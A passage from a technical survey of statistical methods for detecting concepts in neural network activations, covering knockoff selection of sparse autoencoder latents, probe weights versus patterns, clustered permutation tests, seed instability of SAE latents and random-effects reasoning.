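The gain from Hotelling's test depends on where the concept lies relative to the noise. For the hundred weak units with a correlation of 0.01, the test would have about 72% power even if we knew the true covariance matrix, hardly more than the plain sum of squares.

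Both methods assume the two classes have the same covariance, and they need enough data to estimate it. Unlabelled text can help, because the covariance of a mixture of the two classes gives the same Fisher direction as the covariance within them. But the unlabelled text must resemble the labelled examples, or the estimated covariance will be wrong for them.

### Knockoffs

Model-X knockoffs select individual latents while controlling the false discovery rate, even when the latents are correlated. The method pairs each latent with a synthetic variable, called its knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other latents but contains no information about the labels beyond what the real latents provide. A latent counts as a discovery only if it is clearly more useful than its knockoff.

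In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied knockoffs to an SAE for Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative.

1. Keep the 512 latents with the highest average activation, out of 32,768, so that examples far outnumber latents.
2. Estimate the covariance matrix Σ of these latents.
3. Generate the knockoffs as X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹S) + UC. Here X is the table of activations with each latent's average subtracted, S is a diagonal matrix, U is random noise, and C satisfies C′C = 2S − SΣ⁻¹S.
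4. Fit one logistic regression to all 1,024 columns, real and synthetic, with an L1 penalty. For each latent, compute W, the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
5. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + the number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1, and select every latent with W ≥ t.

The last step works because a latent that adds no information is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive values are false discoveries.

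The procedure selected 129 latents, with a threshold of 0.158. By the formula, at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or lower. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The 25% is better read as a minimum. W was positive for 332 latents and zero or negative for the other 180. If irrelevant latents are equally likely to fall on either side of zero, they account for at most about 180 of the positive values, so at least about 150 latents are relevant.

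Enkhbayar also reports that W was 5.4 times as large among the selected latents as among the rejected ones, using the rejected latents' absolute values. Some gap is expected because the selected latents are by definition those with the largest W. Taking the top 129 of 512 values from normally distributed noise would give a ratio of about 2.

A more serious problem is that this way of generating knockoffs assumes that the latents follow a joint normal distribution. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, point out that SAE latents are never negative and usually zero. Latent 26371, which had the third-highest W, was active on only 5.2% of the sentences. Its knockoff would be nonzero on almost all of them, and often negative, so the two are not interchangeable and the 10% limit on false discoveries is no longer guaranteed. The study also used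 a single random draw of knockoffs, and the only accuracy it reports, 77.4%, is on the training data.

Strong correlations make knockoffs less useful even when the normal assumption holds. If two latents with a variance of 1 have a correlation of 0.95 and equal entries in S, those entries can be at most 0.1, so each knockoff has a correlation of at least 0.9 with its original. Enkhbayar used the same entry for all 512 latents, so a single pair of near-duplicates would make every knockoff a near-copy of its original, and the real latents would be hard to tell from their knockoffs.

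Knockoffs also differ from single-unit tests in that they test whether a latent improves predictions when all the other latents are available. If 100 latents are identical copies, none of them adds anything to the rest, so all 100 count as irrelevant. A latent that contains only noise can count as relevant if it helps cancel the noise in another latent.

### Why a probe's weights do not show where a concept is

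The weights of a linear probe are misleading for the same reason. In the two-neuron example, the neuron that carried no information about the concept still got a weight of −0.8, because it cancelled shared noise.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two measurement channels in which the one without the signal gets the larger weight. If we treat the channels as neurons, the averages of the two classes are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the covariance matrix within each class is

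Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15].

Only neuron 1 differs between the classes, but the Fisher direction is proportional to (1, 2). The projection onto this direction has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for neuron 1 alone. Part of neuron 2's large weight comes from scale, because neuron 2 varies much less than neuron 1. If we rescale both neurons to a standard deviation of 1 within the classes, neuron 2's weight is still about 77% of neuron 1's.

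Haufe and colleagues recommend converting the weights into a pattern, which shows how strongly each neuron varies with the probe's output. For a single direction w, the pattern is

a = Σₓw / (w′Σₓw),

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of all the examples together, including the difference between the classes. If the classes are equally common, that difference adds 1.5², or 2.25, to the variance of neuron 1:

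Σₓ = [3.27, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15].

Multiplying this by (1, 2) gives (2.67, 0), and w′Σₓw is also 2.67, so the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly places the concept in neuron 1. For several directions, the formula is A = ΣₓWΣ_ŝ⁻¹, where Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the outputs. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* used this version to find which areas of the cortex contributed to a speech decoder's decisions.

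The choice between weights and patterns also affects how concentrated a concept appears. With the rescaled neurons, the participation ratio of the weights is about 1.9, which suggests that both neurons carry the concept. The participation ratio of the pattern is 1, which corresponds to a single neuron.

The angle between the Fisher direction and the difference of means grows with the correlation in the noise. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) illustrates how the probe becomes more accurate as it turns away from the difference of means, while the activations vary less and less along the probe's direction. In the earlier example, where the concept raised only neuron 1, a correlation of 0.5 turns the Fisher direction by 27 degrees and raises the effect size from 1 to 1.15. A correlation of 0.95 turns it by 44 degrees and raises the effect size to 3.2.

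*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) compared weights and patterns in image classifiers. They inserted known concepts into images, such as a timestamp in some photographs of skin lesions, and took the resulting change in the activations as the concept's true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on all three datasets, patterns were closer to the true direction, while the weights of a linear classifier separated the images better. The first result follows partly from how they defined the true direction. For a yes-or-no concept, the pattern is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and they defined the true direction as a similar difference.

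Converting a Fisher direction into a pattern returns the same differences that a single-unit search measures. The pattern shows which neurons change with the concept, while the weights show how to combine neurons to detect it. The pattern does not show which neurons the model uses, and it can include neurons that respond to something that merely accompanies the concept.

### Tokens, pairs and repeated answers

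Correlated examples can cause false alarms even in a test of a single neuron. Suppose we have ten documents with a concept and ten without it, and record a neuron's activation on 50 tokens from each. If tokens from the same document have a correlation of r, the 1,000 tokens are worth

1,000 / (1 + 49r)

independent ones. With r = 0.1, that is about 169. A test that treats the tokens as independent will give false alarms about 42% of the time at the 0.05 level, and shuffling the tokens' labels will not help, because it also treats them as independent.

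The remedy is to shuffle the labels of whole documents. In this invented example, six documents have 100 tokens each, and a neuron has these average activations.

| Documents | Average activation in each |
|---|---|
| With the concept | 1.4, 1.1, 0.6 |
| Without the concept | 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 |

The difference between the two groups is 0.53. If the standard deviation within each document is 2, shuffling all 600 tokens gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.0007. But there are only 20 ways to choose which three of the six documents have the concept. Two of those choices give a difference at least as large as the real one, so the correct p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

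With three documents per class, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.05, however many tokens each document contains. Five per class allow 252 arrangements and a p-value as low as 0.004. Collecting more documents therefore helps much more than collecting more tokens from each. Moving a whole document, with all its tokens and activations, also preserves the correlations between units, so one shuffle accounts for dependence among both examples and neurons.

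Researchers often write each sentence in two versions, one with the concept and one without, so that topic and length match. A permutation test should then swap labels at random within each pair, which allows 1,024 arrangements for ten pairs. Ignoring the pairs usually makes the test miss real effects rather than find false ones. With 50 pairs, an effect size of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.8 between the two versions, swapping within pairs detects the concept about 99% of the time, while shuffling labels across all 100 sentences detects it about half the time.

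When a dataset contains repeated answers to the same question, the correct way to shuffle labels depends on how those answers are labeled. If every answer to a question has the same label, the answers should still share one label after shuffling, as with examples from the same document. If some answers to a question are honest and others deceptive, a researcher can shuffle the labels within each question. This tests whether the activations distinguish honest from deceptive answers to the same question, so differences between questions cannot produce a positive result.

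The same logic applies to the uncertainty in a probe's score. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 80% of 1,000 held-out answers, 50 to each of 20 questions. If the answers were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 77.5% to 82.5%. If the probe's errors on answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the interval should run from about 70% to 90%. We can estimate the interval without knowing the correlation by drawing 20 questions at random with replacement, keeping all the answers to each, recomputing the accuracy, and repeating this a few thousand times. With only 20 questions, the resulting interval tends to be slightly too narrow.

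The choice of group depends on what the result is meant to cover. The SHADE-Arena test of deception probes included 700 runs per model but only 14 scenarios. Resampling runs shows how a probe might perform on more runs of those 14 scenarios, while resampling scenarios gives a better idea of how it might perform on new scenarios.

### Grouping latents that fire together

Correlations between units complicate a test, but they can also reveal which units belong together. Bhalla and colleagues use these correlations to search for manifolds, curved shapes that represent a range of values, such as a circle for the days of the week. They distinguish three ways SAE latents might represent a manifold.

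- In capture, a few latents act as coordinates for the whole shape, and all of them fire at every point on it.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own small region, so two latents from the same manifold rarely fire together.
- In dilution, many latents cover overlapping regions. Some pairs fire together and others exclude each other.

Correlation is a poor guide to these groups, because two latents can be correlated only through a third. Bhalla and colleagues instead fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They record each latent i as sᵢ = 1 if it fires and −1 if it does not, and model the probability of a firing pattern as

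p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is zero exactly when latents i and j are independent given all the others. For example, if A is coupled to B and B to C, each with a strength of 1, and every h is zero, A and C have a correlation of 0.58 even though the coupling between them is zero.

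The next step is to sort the latents into communities that are strongly coupled, whether positively or negatively. Within a community, mostly positive couplings indicate capture, mostly negative ones indicate shattering, and a mixture indicates dilution. The last step is to check whether each community's activations vary mainly along a few dimensions, as they should for a manifold.

The first test of the method used artificial data containing 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, with four present at a time. SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents per input. With more active latents, the shapes became diluted, but the couplings could still recover the groups.

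They then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and studied concepts such as colour, temperature, age and year. The SAEs needed far more latents to reconstruct each manifold than it had dimensions, which indicates dilution. Among the latents for years, some fired on years with the same last digit, and others followed the decade. No single latent would detect a particular year well, but a combination of the two kinds could.

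Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of grouping latents, using the three best latents for each of colour, weekday and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three concepts clearly, and so did a simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does. Correlation between activations did not separate them clearly, and neither did similarity between decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues had used to find the weekday circle. A test on only nine latents is weak evidence about which measure is best, and this one does not show that the Ising model improves on simple counts of joint firing.

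Without using labels, the method also found communities for temperature, colour and political bias in an SAE with 32,768 latents. Another, which the researchers had not been looking for, appeared to represent uncertainty about scientific measurements. These are selected examples, so they don't show how many of the communities correspond to real concepts.

The method has particular trouble with rare shattered concepts. Suppose seven latents each respond to one weekday, and weekdays make up 1% of tokens. Each latent fires on one token in 700. Two independent latents would fire together on about one token in 490,000, so we would need about 1.5 million tokens with no joint firing to have good evidence that two of them exclude each other. The model also has about 537 million possible couplings for 32,768 latents, and it ignores how strongly each latent fires.

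It is also unclear how well the shapes describe what the model computes. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from one weekday to the next, the model's predictions changed smoothly. Gupta and colleagues found that the stretches between weekdays are essentially empty. The two results are compatible, because a gradual mixture of "Wednesday" and "Thursday" would produce smooth changes even if the model never used the points in between.

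Bhalla and colleagues call grouping latents after training a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups. Goodfire, where many of them work, says in its summary of the work, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, that it is developing new architectures to find manifolds directly.

Such groups could supply the ready-made sets that joint tests of neural networks lack. Because the grouping uses no labels, a researcher can run a joint test on each group and still calibrate it with shuffled labels. In the earlier example of a concept split across eleven latents, the summed z-score shifted by 4.7 in a group of 50 latents. It would shift by about 10 in a group containing only those eleven.

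A group of latents provides less evidence when they tend to fire together. If the 50 latents have an average correlation of 0.1, they provide only about as much evidence as 8.5 independent ones. The shift then falls from 4.7 standard deviations to 1.9, which a test at the 0.05 level would detect about 61% of the time.

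## When the features themselves change

A joint test on a group of latents is repeatable only if the group still exists when the test is run again. The units that detection relies on can change in three ways, and each casts doubt on a different kind of claim.

| What changes | Claim at risk | Claim that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher retrains the SAE from another seed and gets other latents | "The model has one latent for this concept" | "The model's activations carry this concept" |
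| A developer retrains the network and gets other neurons | "Networks of this kind keep the concept in a few neurons" | "This network does" |
| The wording of the input changes and other latents become active | "These latents are active whenever the concept is present" | "These latents separated the examples we tested" |

A linear probe on the raw activations does not use an SAE, so retraining the SAE cannot affect it. The probe can still fail on new wording, as Kumar found with pirate and poet styles, and its weights no longer apply if the network itself is retrained.

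### Latents that do not reappear

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual latents reappear across training runs. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. The SAEs received the same tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. All were TopK SAEs, which keep the strongest latents on each token (here 64) and set the rest to zero.

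A latent counts as reappearing in another SAE if the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and that of some latent there is at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it did so in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable, though another table in the paper lists 45% and 8% for what seems to be the same setting.

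As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%. Across models, it ranged from 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B to 47% in a middle layer of Pythia-160M with a larger dictionary. Changing the data as well as the seed would probably increase the unstable share, since many latents had no match between SAEs trained on different data.

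Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. They also contribute less to the SAE's reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for the difference in firing rate, and the reconstruction still worsened much less. Automated descriptions of unstable latents mention a "substring" 39% of the time, as in "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words", compared with 11% for stable latents. A search for a broad concept is therefore more likely to find a stable latent than you would expect from the 52% figure.

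The stable share collapsed in a control experiment that trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights, so stability depends on something the network has learned, not just on the SAE's training. Automated descriptions did not reliably distinguish the trained network from the random one, because latents from the random network could also get high interpretability scores.

### One plane, two sets of axes

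A latent from one SAE can fail to reappear in another even when both capture the same concept. Suppose a concept occupies a plane, as the days of the week do. One dictionary has latents at 0 and 90 degrees in that plane, and another has them at 45 and 135 degrees. The cosine between any latent in the first and any latent in the second has a magnitude of about 0.71, so no latent has an exact match even though both pairs span the same plane.

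| | Latent at 45° | Latent at 135° |
|---|---|---|
| Latent at 0° | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Latent at 90° | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The best match for every latent has a cosine of 0.71, so the dictionaries share no latents at a threshold of 0.8 and all of them at 0.7, the threshold Gerasimov and colleagues used. The planes are identical, but neither threshold measures that.

*When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (Tajfar and Tajfar, 2026) reports a similar effect in small dictionaries trained on artificial data. At a standard threshold, 55% of the true features changed between "recovered" and "not recovered" across three seeds, while the average best cosine moved by at most 0.0054. The paper is a preprint by two independent researchers, who used AI agents to draft the proofs and experiment code and did not test real language models. But it illustrates why the share of matched latents should be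 reported with the distribution of cosines.

Comparing the planes themselves avoids the threshold. If each dictionary's axes are perpendicular and of length 1, the overlap between two r-dimensional subspaces is

overlap = (sum of the squared cosines between all pairs of axes) / r.

In the example, the overlap is 4 × 0.5 / 2 = 1, so the planes are the same. Two random r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of r/d, which is about 0.003 for planes in GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

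The choice of axes also affects a detection test. Suppose the concept shifts the average activation along the 0-degree axis by an effect size of 0.5, the noise is equal in every direction, and each class has 100 examples. The table gives the power of two tests at the 0.05 level.

| Test | Axes at 0° and 90° | Axes at 45° and 135° |
|---|---|---|
| The best single axis, named in advance | 94% | 71% |
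| Both axes together | 90% | 90% |

Testing one axis works slightly better than the joint test when the dictionary lines up with the concept, and much worse when it does not. The joint test gives the same result for both dictionaries because Hotelling's test does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Other researchers can therefore check the claim that a plane carries the concept, even if they trained their dictionary with a different seed.

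This test should take as input the raw activations projected onto the plane, not the latents' own outputs. Latent outputs are never negative, so latents at 0 and 90 degrees can only represent points in the quarter of the plane between them, and latents at 45 and 135 degrees represent a different quarter.

### Are the subspaces really reproducible?

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that this is what happens to many unstable latents. They measured how many dimensions a set of decoder directions fills with the effective rank,

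exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ),

where pₖ is the k-th singular value of the matrix of directions divided by the sum of them all. It equals r if the directions spread evenly over r dimensions. Unstable latents had an effective rank of about 450 to 500 out of 768, and an equal number of stable ones had about 620. The main dimensions of one seed's unstable latents also accounted for another seed's unstable latents about as well as that seed's own main dimensions did.

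That agreement has to be judged against a high baseline, because a random subspace of 450 dimensions would already contain 59% of the squared length of any direction in the space. Some agreement is also inevitable because all the SAEs reconstruct the same activations and must cover the directions in which those activations vary most. Comparing subspaces in the random GPT-2 would have been a good way to check how much, but that control compared only individual latents.

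Gerasimov and colleagues provide better evidence with a logistic regression trained to predict from a latent's direction whether it was unstable. When they applied it to another seed, the F1 score was between 0.67 and 0.73, almost the same as within a single seed. Calling every latent unstable would score about 0.18. Unstable latents therefore occupy a recognisable region of the space, and that region stays in the same place when the seed changes.

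They also built an artificial example in 32 dimensions, with 80 features pointing in unrelated directions and 20 confined to one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. Crowding features into a plane is therefore enough to produce instability, but the probability is lower than it would be if the SAEs had only chosen different axes within the plane. If an SAE's latents were spread around the plane, nearly every direction in it would be within 45 degrees of a latent and would pass the 0.7 threshold. Presumably the learned latents also mixed in directions from outside the plane.

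A region of 450 dimensions is too large to test directly with 100 examples per class, because the covariance matrix in Hotelling's test can't be inverted. The useful subspaces are much smaller, such as the span of a few latents that tend to fire together. A researcher can find such a group in one SAE, compute its overlap with the closest group in an SAE trained from another seed, and run the joint test only if the overlap is far above r/d. Finding the group and computing the overlap don't use the labels, so they don't affect the test's false alarm rate.

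### Training for consistency

The alternative is to make the latents themselves more reproducible, which depends a good deal on the type of SAE. In GPT-2, SAEs with an ordinary activity penalty had less than 1% unstable latents, but they explained 83% to 86% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the main TopK SAEs. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, combined stability and explained variance better. One with about 93 active latents explained 90% of the variance with 4% of its latents unstable, while a TopK SAE that explained as much had 12% unstable.

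Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, blame the encoder. A standard SAE computes all its latents in a single step, and the result is often not the best sparse description of the input that the dictionary allows. Training then adjusts the dictionary to fit these poor descriptions. Their method, ConSDL, drops the encoder and uses sparse coding, which solves a separate problem for each input x:

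minimise ½‖x − Wa − b‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ), with every aⱼ ≥ 0.

The columns of W are the dictionary directions, and λ controls how many of them the solution uses. The penalty shrinks the coefficients, so ConSDL then re-estimates the nonzero ones without the penalty. Another penalty discourages directions that are active on the same input from becoming too similar.

Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six kinds of SAE on two image models and two language models, using three seeds for each setting. When they paired the latents of two ConSDL runs, the average cosine between paired directions was 0.84, and the average correlation between their activations was 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of the six SAEs, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best SAE on each measure. The gain over the best SAEs is therefore mainly in the activations, which detection tests use.

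A high consistency score can be misleading if the dictionary contains many near-duplicate directions, because a direction with many copies is easy to match. Without the similarity penalty, ConSDL scored 0.85 for directions on one image model, compared with 0.78 for the full method in the same setting. But in the version without the penalty, 5,564 of the 12,288 directions were near-duplicates of others.

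Dictionaries can also be consistent across seeds and still be wrong. On artificial data, where Choi and colleagues knew the true directions, dictionaries that agreed across seeds had usually recovered them (a correlation of 0.90). However, those data were sparse sums of fixed directions, as the method assumes. An error that the training objective rewards, such as absorption, can appear from every seed, so two SAEs could agree perfectly on a "starts with S" latent that misses "short".

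Consistency also did not make concepts easier to find in a few latents. On the 113 classification tasks from the earlier comparison of SAEs and probes, the best five ConSDL latents had an average AUROC of 0.78 in Pythia-160M, compared with 0.80 for the best SAEs. Choi and colleagues tested only small models. Solving a separate problem for every input also makes training slower.

### Neurons in a retrained network

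A neuron's position in a layer does not determine its role across networks. Swapping two neurons in a feed-forward layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. Neuron 8079 in layer 23, which switched Llama 3.1 8B between naming a state and naming its capital, would therefore be no more likely to play that role in a retrained copy than any other neuron in the layer. The copy might also divide the role among several neurons, which would be a bigger change than reordering.

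In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks could at least share a dictionary, using four language models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent, such as latent 500, must stand for the same thing in all four. During training, a vote across the models determines which latents activate for a piece of text, and each model's latents must help to reconstruct the other models' activations.

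The shared dictionary explained 80% of the variance in the activations on average, compared with 83% for separate SAEs. When latents were selected for each model independently, their activations were 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as those of separate SAEs matched afterwards. But the training objective enforces this agreement, so the result shows only that a common dictionary can describe four networks, which is all Ognev and colleagues claim. It doesn't show that the networks would have learned the same features independently.

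### Latents that depend on the wording

Even with one network and one SAE, the active latents change from sentence to sentence. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether adjectives simply add latents to those already active for a noun, so that "yellow shovel" activates the latents for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". They put 200 nouns in the sentence "This is a …", added up to five adjectives to each, and recorded which latents were active on the noun itself.

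The adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the latents active on the bare noun. The share rose with each added adjective and was often higher in deeper layers. If a noun activates 60 latents and an adjective replaces 24 of them with others, the bare noun and the phrase share only 36 of the 84 latents active on either.

The result was broadly similar for models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. TopK SAEs cannot avoid this result, because they keep a fixed number of latents, so each new one must displace another. Other SAEs could in principle keep all the latents, and sufficiently wide ones did on artificial data. Absorption is probably not the main cause, since SAEs designed to reduce it showed the same pattern.

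Part of the loss may have little to do with meaning, because an adjective also moves the noun one place and changes the word before it. A latent for "noun directly after 'a'" should therefore switch off. Bolik and colleagues also applied the same SAE to earlier layers to check whether the lost latents had been active there. In middle layers, about 60% had been. Most of these had an input close to zero on the noun at the later layer, so their signal had faded rather than been actively suppressed.

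Pooling can help when individual latents miss some mentions of a concept. Suppose a latent fires on every plain mention, on 60% of the mentions with an adjective, and on nothing else. Its AUROC is 1 on plain mentions and 0.80 on the others. If ten such latents missed mentions independently, at least one would fire on 99.99% of the mentions with an adjective, but if they all missed the same mentions, ten would be no better than one. Measuring how much their misses overlap requires examples in many wordings. A subset scan, which selects inputs along with neurons, could show which latents fire on which wordings.

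### Fixed and random effects

A result found with certain wordings, seeds and networks may not extend to others. Statisticians call such a factor fixed if the conclusion covers only the cases tested, and random if those cases represent a larger population.

The psychologist Herbert Clark made this distinction famous in 1973 with *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Researchers would give many people the same list of, say, 20 nouns and 20 verbs, average each person's reading times, and test the difference across people. A significant result suggests that other people would also read those 20 nouns faster than those 20 verbs. It doesn't show that people read nouns faster than verbs in general, because another 20 nouns might give a different result.

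Clark's remedy was to combine a test across people, F₁, with a test across words, F₂:

min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂).

If F₁ is 8 and F₂ is 6, both separate tests would usually be significant, but the combined statistic, min F′, is 3.4, which is below the 0.05 cutoff for any number of people and words. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, estimated the error rates by simulation. In extreme cases, the separate tests gave at least ten times as many false alarms as intended. When the words differed little from one another, the combined test missed real effects.

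The same arithmetic applies to seeds. Suppose we train five SAEs from different seeds and measure how much better each one detects a concept than a baseline does. Say the true improvements have a standard deviation of 0.03 between seeds, and the limited number of examples adds an error of 0.01 to each measurement.

| What the average describes | Standard error |
|---|---|
| These five SAEs | √(0.01² / 5) = 0.0045 |
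| SAEs trained this way in general | √((0.03² + 0.01²) / 5) = 0.014 |

An average improvement of 0.02 is more than four standard errors above zero for these five SAEs, but only 1.4 standard errors above zero for SAEs in general, so a researcher who treats the seeds as fixed can report a convincing gain that may well reverse with a new seed.

For the wider claim, even an unlimited number of examples would reduce the second standard error only to 0.013, while using 20 seeds instead of five would halve it to 0.007. Both calculations assume that each SAE has its own test examples. If all five share one set, their errors may rise and fall together, and the standard errors could be as high as 0.010 and 0.017, respectively.

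### Counting seeds instead of averaging them

Averaging accuracy or AUROC over seeds has a further problem, which Carsten Allefeld and colleagues pointed out in 2016 for brain imaging. Researchers in that field used to compute a classifier's accuracy for each participant and test whether the average was above chance. As *Evidence against the Detectability of a Hippocampal Place Code* explains, a participant's true accuracy cannot be below chance, because the worst case is that the brain pattern carries no information. The true average is therefore above chance if even one participant has the effect, so a significant result rejects only the claim that nobody has it and does not support a claim about people in general.

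Suppose we select one latent for a concept from each of 20 SAEs and score each latent on new examples. Four of the latents have a true AUROC of 0.9, and the other 16 have 0.5. The average is 0.58, and a one-sided t-test against 0.5 is significant, even though four-fifths of the latents do no better than chance.

Testing each SAE separately and counting the successes is more informative. *Imaging of neural oscillations with embedded inferential and group prevalence statistics* does this with a binomial test of the null hypothesis that the share of the population with the effect, γ, is no larger than some value γ₀. If each test uses the 0.05 level, the probability of a positive result under that hypothesis is at most γ₀ + 0.05(1 − γ₀). We can then calculate how large a γ₀ the binomial test rejects when every SAE gives a positive result.

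| Seeds, all positive | We can conclude that the concept is detectable in more than |
|---|---|
| 3 | 34% of seeds |
| 5 | 53% of seeds |
| 20 | 85% of seeds |

Three seeds, a common number in SAE research, are too few to establish that a result holds for most seeds, even if all three agree. With five seeds, a single failure prevents that conclusion. *Bayesian inference of population prevalence* replaces the binomial test with a range of plausible values for γ, and allows each test to use an effect size cutoff instead of statistical significance.

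Counting also removes the need to match units. Each SAE or network gets its own joint test on its own latents or neurons, and only the yes-or-no results are counted, so counting works for retrained networks whose neurons have no counterparts. However, each participant supplies new data, whereas researchers usually test every seed on the same labelled examples. An unlucky set of examples could then produce five false alarms at once, so each seed should have its own set.

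### Where interpretability scores get their variation

A random-effects model can estimate how much each of several sources of variation contributes. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) used one in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* to analyze the automated scores that researchers use to judge whether a latent is interpretable. For each score, one language model reads texts that activate the latent and writes a description, and another tries to predict from that description where the latent will fire.

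They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of texts from it, the model that wrote the description, and the wording of the description, and they also compared three SAEs for each of two language models. The total variance is then a sum of parts:

σ²_total = σ²_latent + σ²_texts + σ²_draw + σ²_explainer + σ²_wording + σ²_SAE + σ²_rest.

One of the four scores measures how well the strength of a latent on each token can be predicted. For that score in Pythia-160M, the random draw of texts accounted for 59% of the variance, and the choice of SAE for less than 7%. For all four scores and both models, the four choices together accounted for more variance than the SAE did. A difference in score between two papers' SAEs may therefore come from the random draw of texts.

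Van der Ben and colleagues also used the intraclass correlation to measure how well a score distinguishes between latents. This is the variance between latents divided by the sum of that variance and the variance within each latent as conditions change. It is 1 if each latent's score stays the same across conditions.

| What changes, in Pythia-160M | Predicting activation strength | Detecting active passages |
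|---|---|---|
| Draw of texts | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The contrast in the first column illustrates Clark's fallacy. Rewording a description hardly changes which latents score well if the texts stay the same, so the score appears reliable, but with a new draw of texts the ranking is no better than chance. This problem doesn't show up in the average over all latents, which for the detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four collections of texts, ranging from general web text to computer code.

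Averaging over several draws can make a score more reliable if it already has some reliability. If one draw has an intraclass correlation of c, the average of m draws has a correlation of mc / (1 + (m − 1)c). Raising the detection score's correlation from 0.18 to 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take about 14 draws. No number of draws would help the other score, because it has no measurable consistency.

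The estimate for the SAE is the least certain part of the study. With only three SAEs, the 95% interval for a variance runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times it. Van der Ben and colleagues describe their figures as approximate and did not retrain any SAE from a new seed. Adding the seed as another factor would show how much a latent's score depends on it.

### One deployed model

Someone auditing a deployed model could object that most of this is irrelevant to their work. The model's neurons will not change while it is in use, and the auditor doesn't need to know what another training run would have produced.

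Psychologists had a similar argument about words. In *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) criticised how researchers had applied Clark's advice. According to seminar slides by Schuurman (2011), they objected that researchers do not always choose words randomly and independently, and that carefully matching the words between conditions greatly reduces the bias. When the words are matched this way, the test across people is enough.

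The objection is right when the claim is about one particular network. In the claim "neuron 8079 in this model tracks the concept", both the neuron and the model are fixed. The auditor needs the smaller standard error, and an effect that exists only in this copy of the model is still worth finding.

But the objection does not apply to the inputs. Users will write sentences that the auditor never tested, so the tested wordings and topics are only a sample, even if the neurons are fixed. For example, an auditor who builds a monitor from latents that fire on "shovel" needs to know whether they also fire on "rusty yellow shovel".

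An SAE is separate from the deployed model, so an auditor can freeze one and use it as a measuring instrument. The auditor can then test how well a particular latent detects deception without training SAEs from other seeds. Those additional SAEs are necessary to support a claim that the model "has a deception latent" or spreads deception over 40 latents, because another SAE of the same model might give a different count.

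An auditor who will keep one SAE fixed can even choose the best of several. With the figures from the earlier example, the best of five SAEs would on average appear to be 0.037 better than a typical one. About 0.033 of this would be real, and the other 0.004 would be luck that disappears on new examples. But the auditor would have to repeat the selection, or at least the test, after any update that changes the model's weights.

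## What a positive result shows

Suppose a joint test for the concept "this statement is false" gives a p-value of 0.001 on one layer of a model. Even if the researcher shuffled the labels correctly, the result may show less than it seems to. A network with random weights might pass the same test. The researcher may have picked the layer because it looked promising on the same examples, or the false statements may simply be longer than the true ones. The model may also carry the information without using it. Single-neuron tests and probes have the same problems, though not always to the same degree.

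### Control tasks

Label shuffling tests only whether the activations predict the labels better than chance. A probe can pass this test by recognising individual words. If "dog" is always a noun in the dataset, a probe that recognises "dog" gets its part of speech right whether or not the network represents parts of speech.

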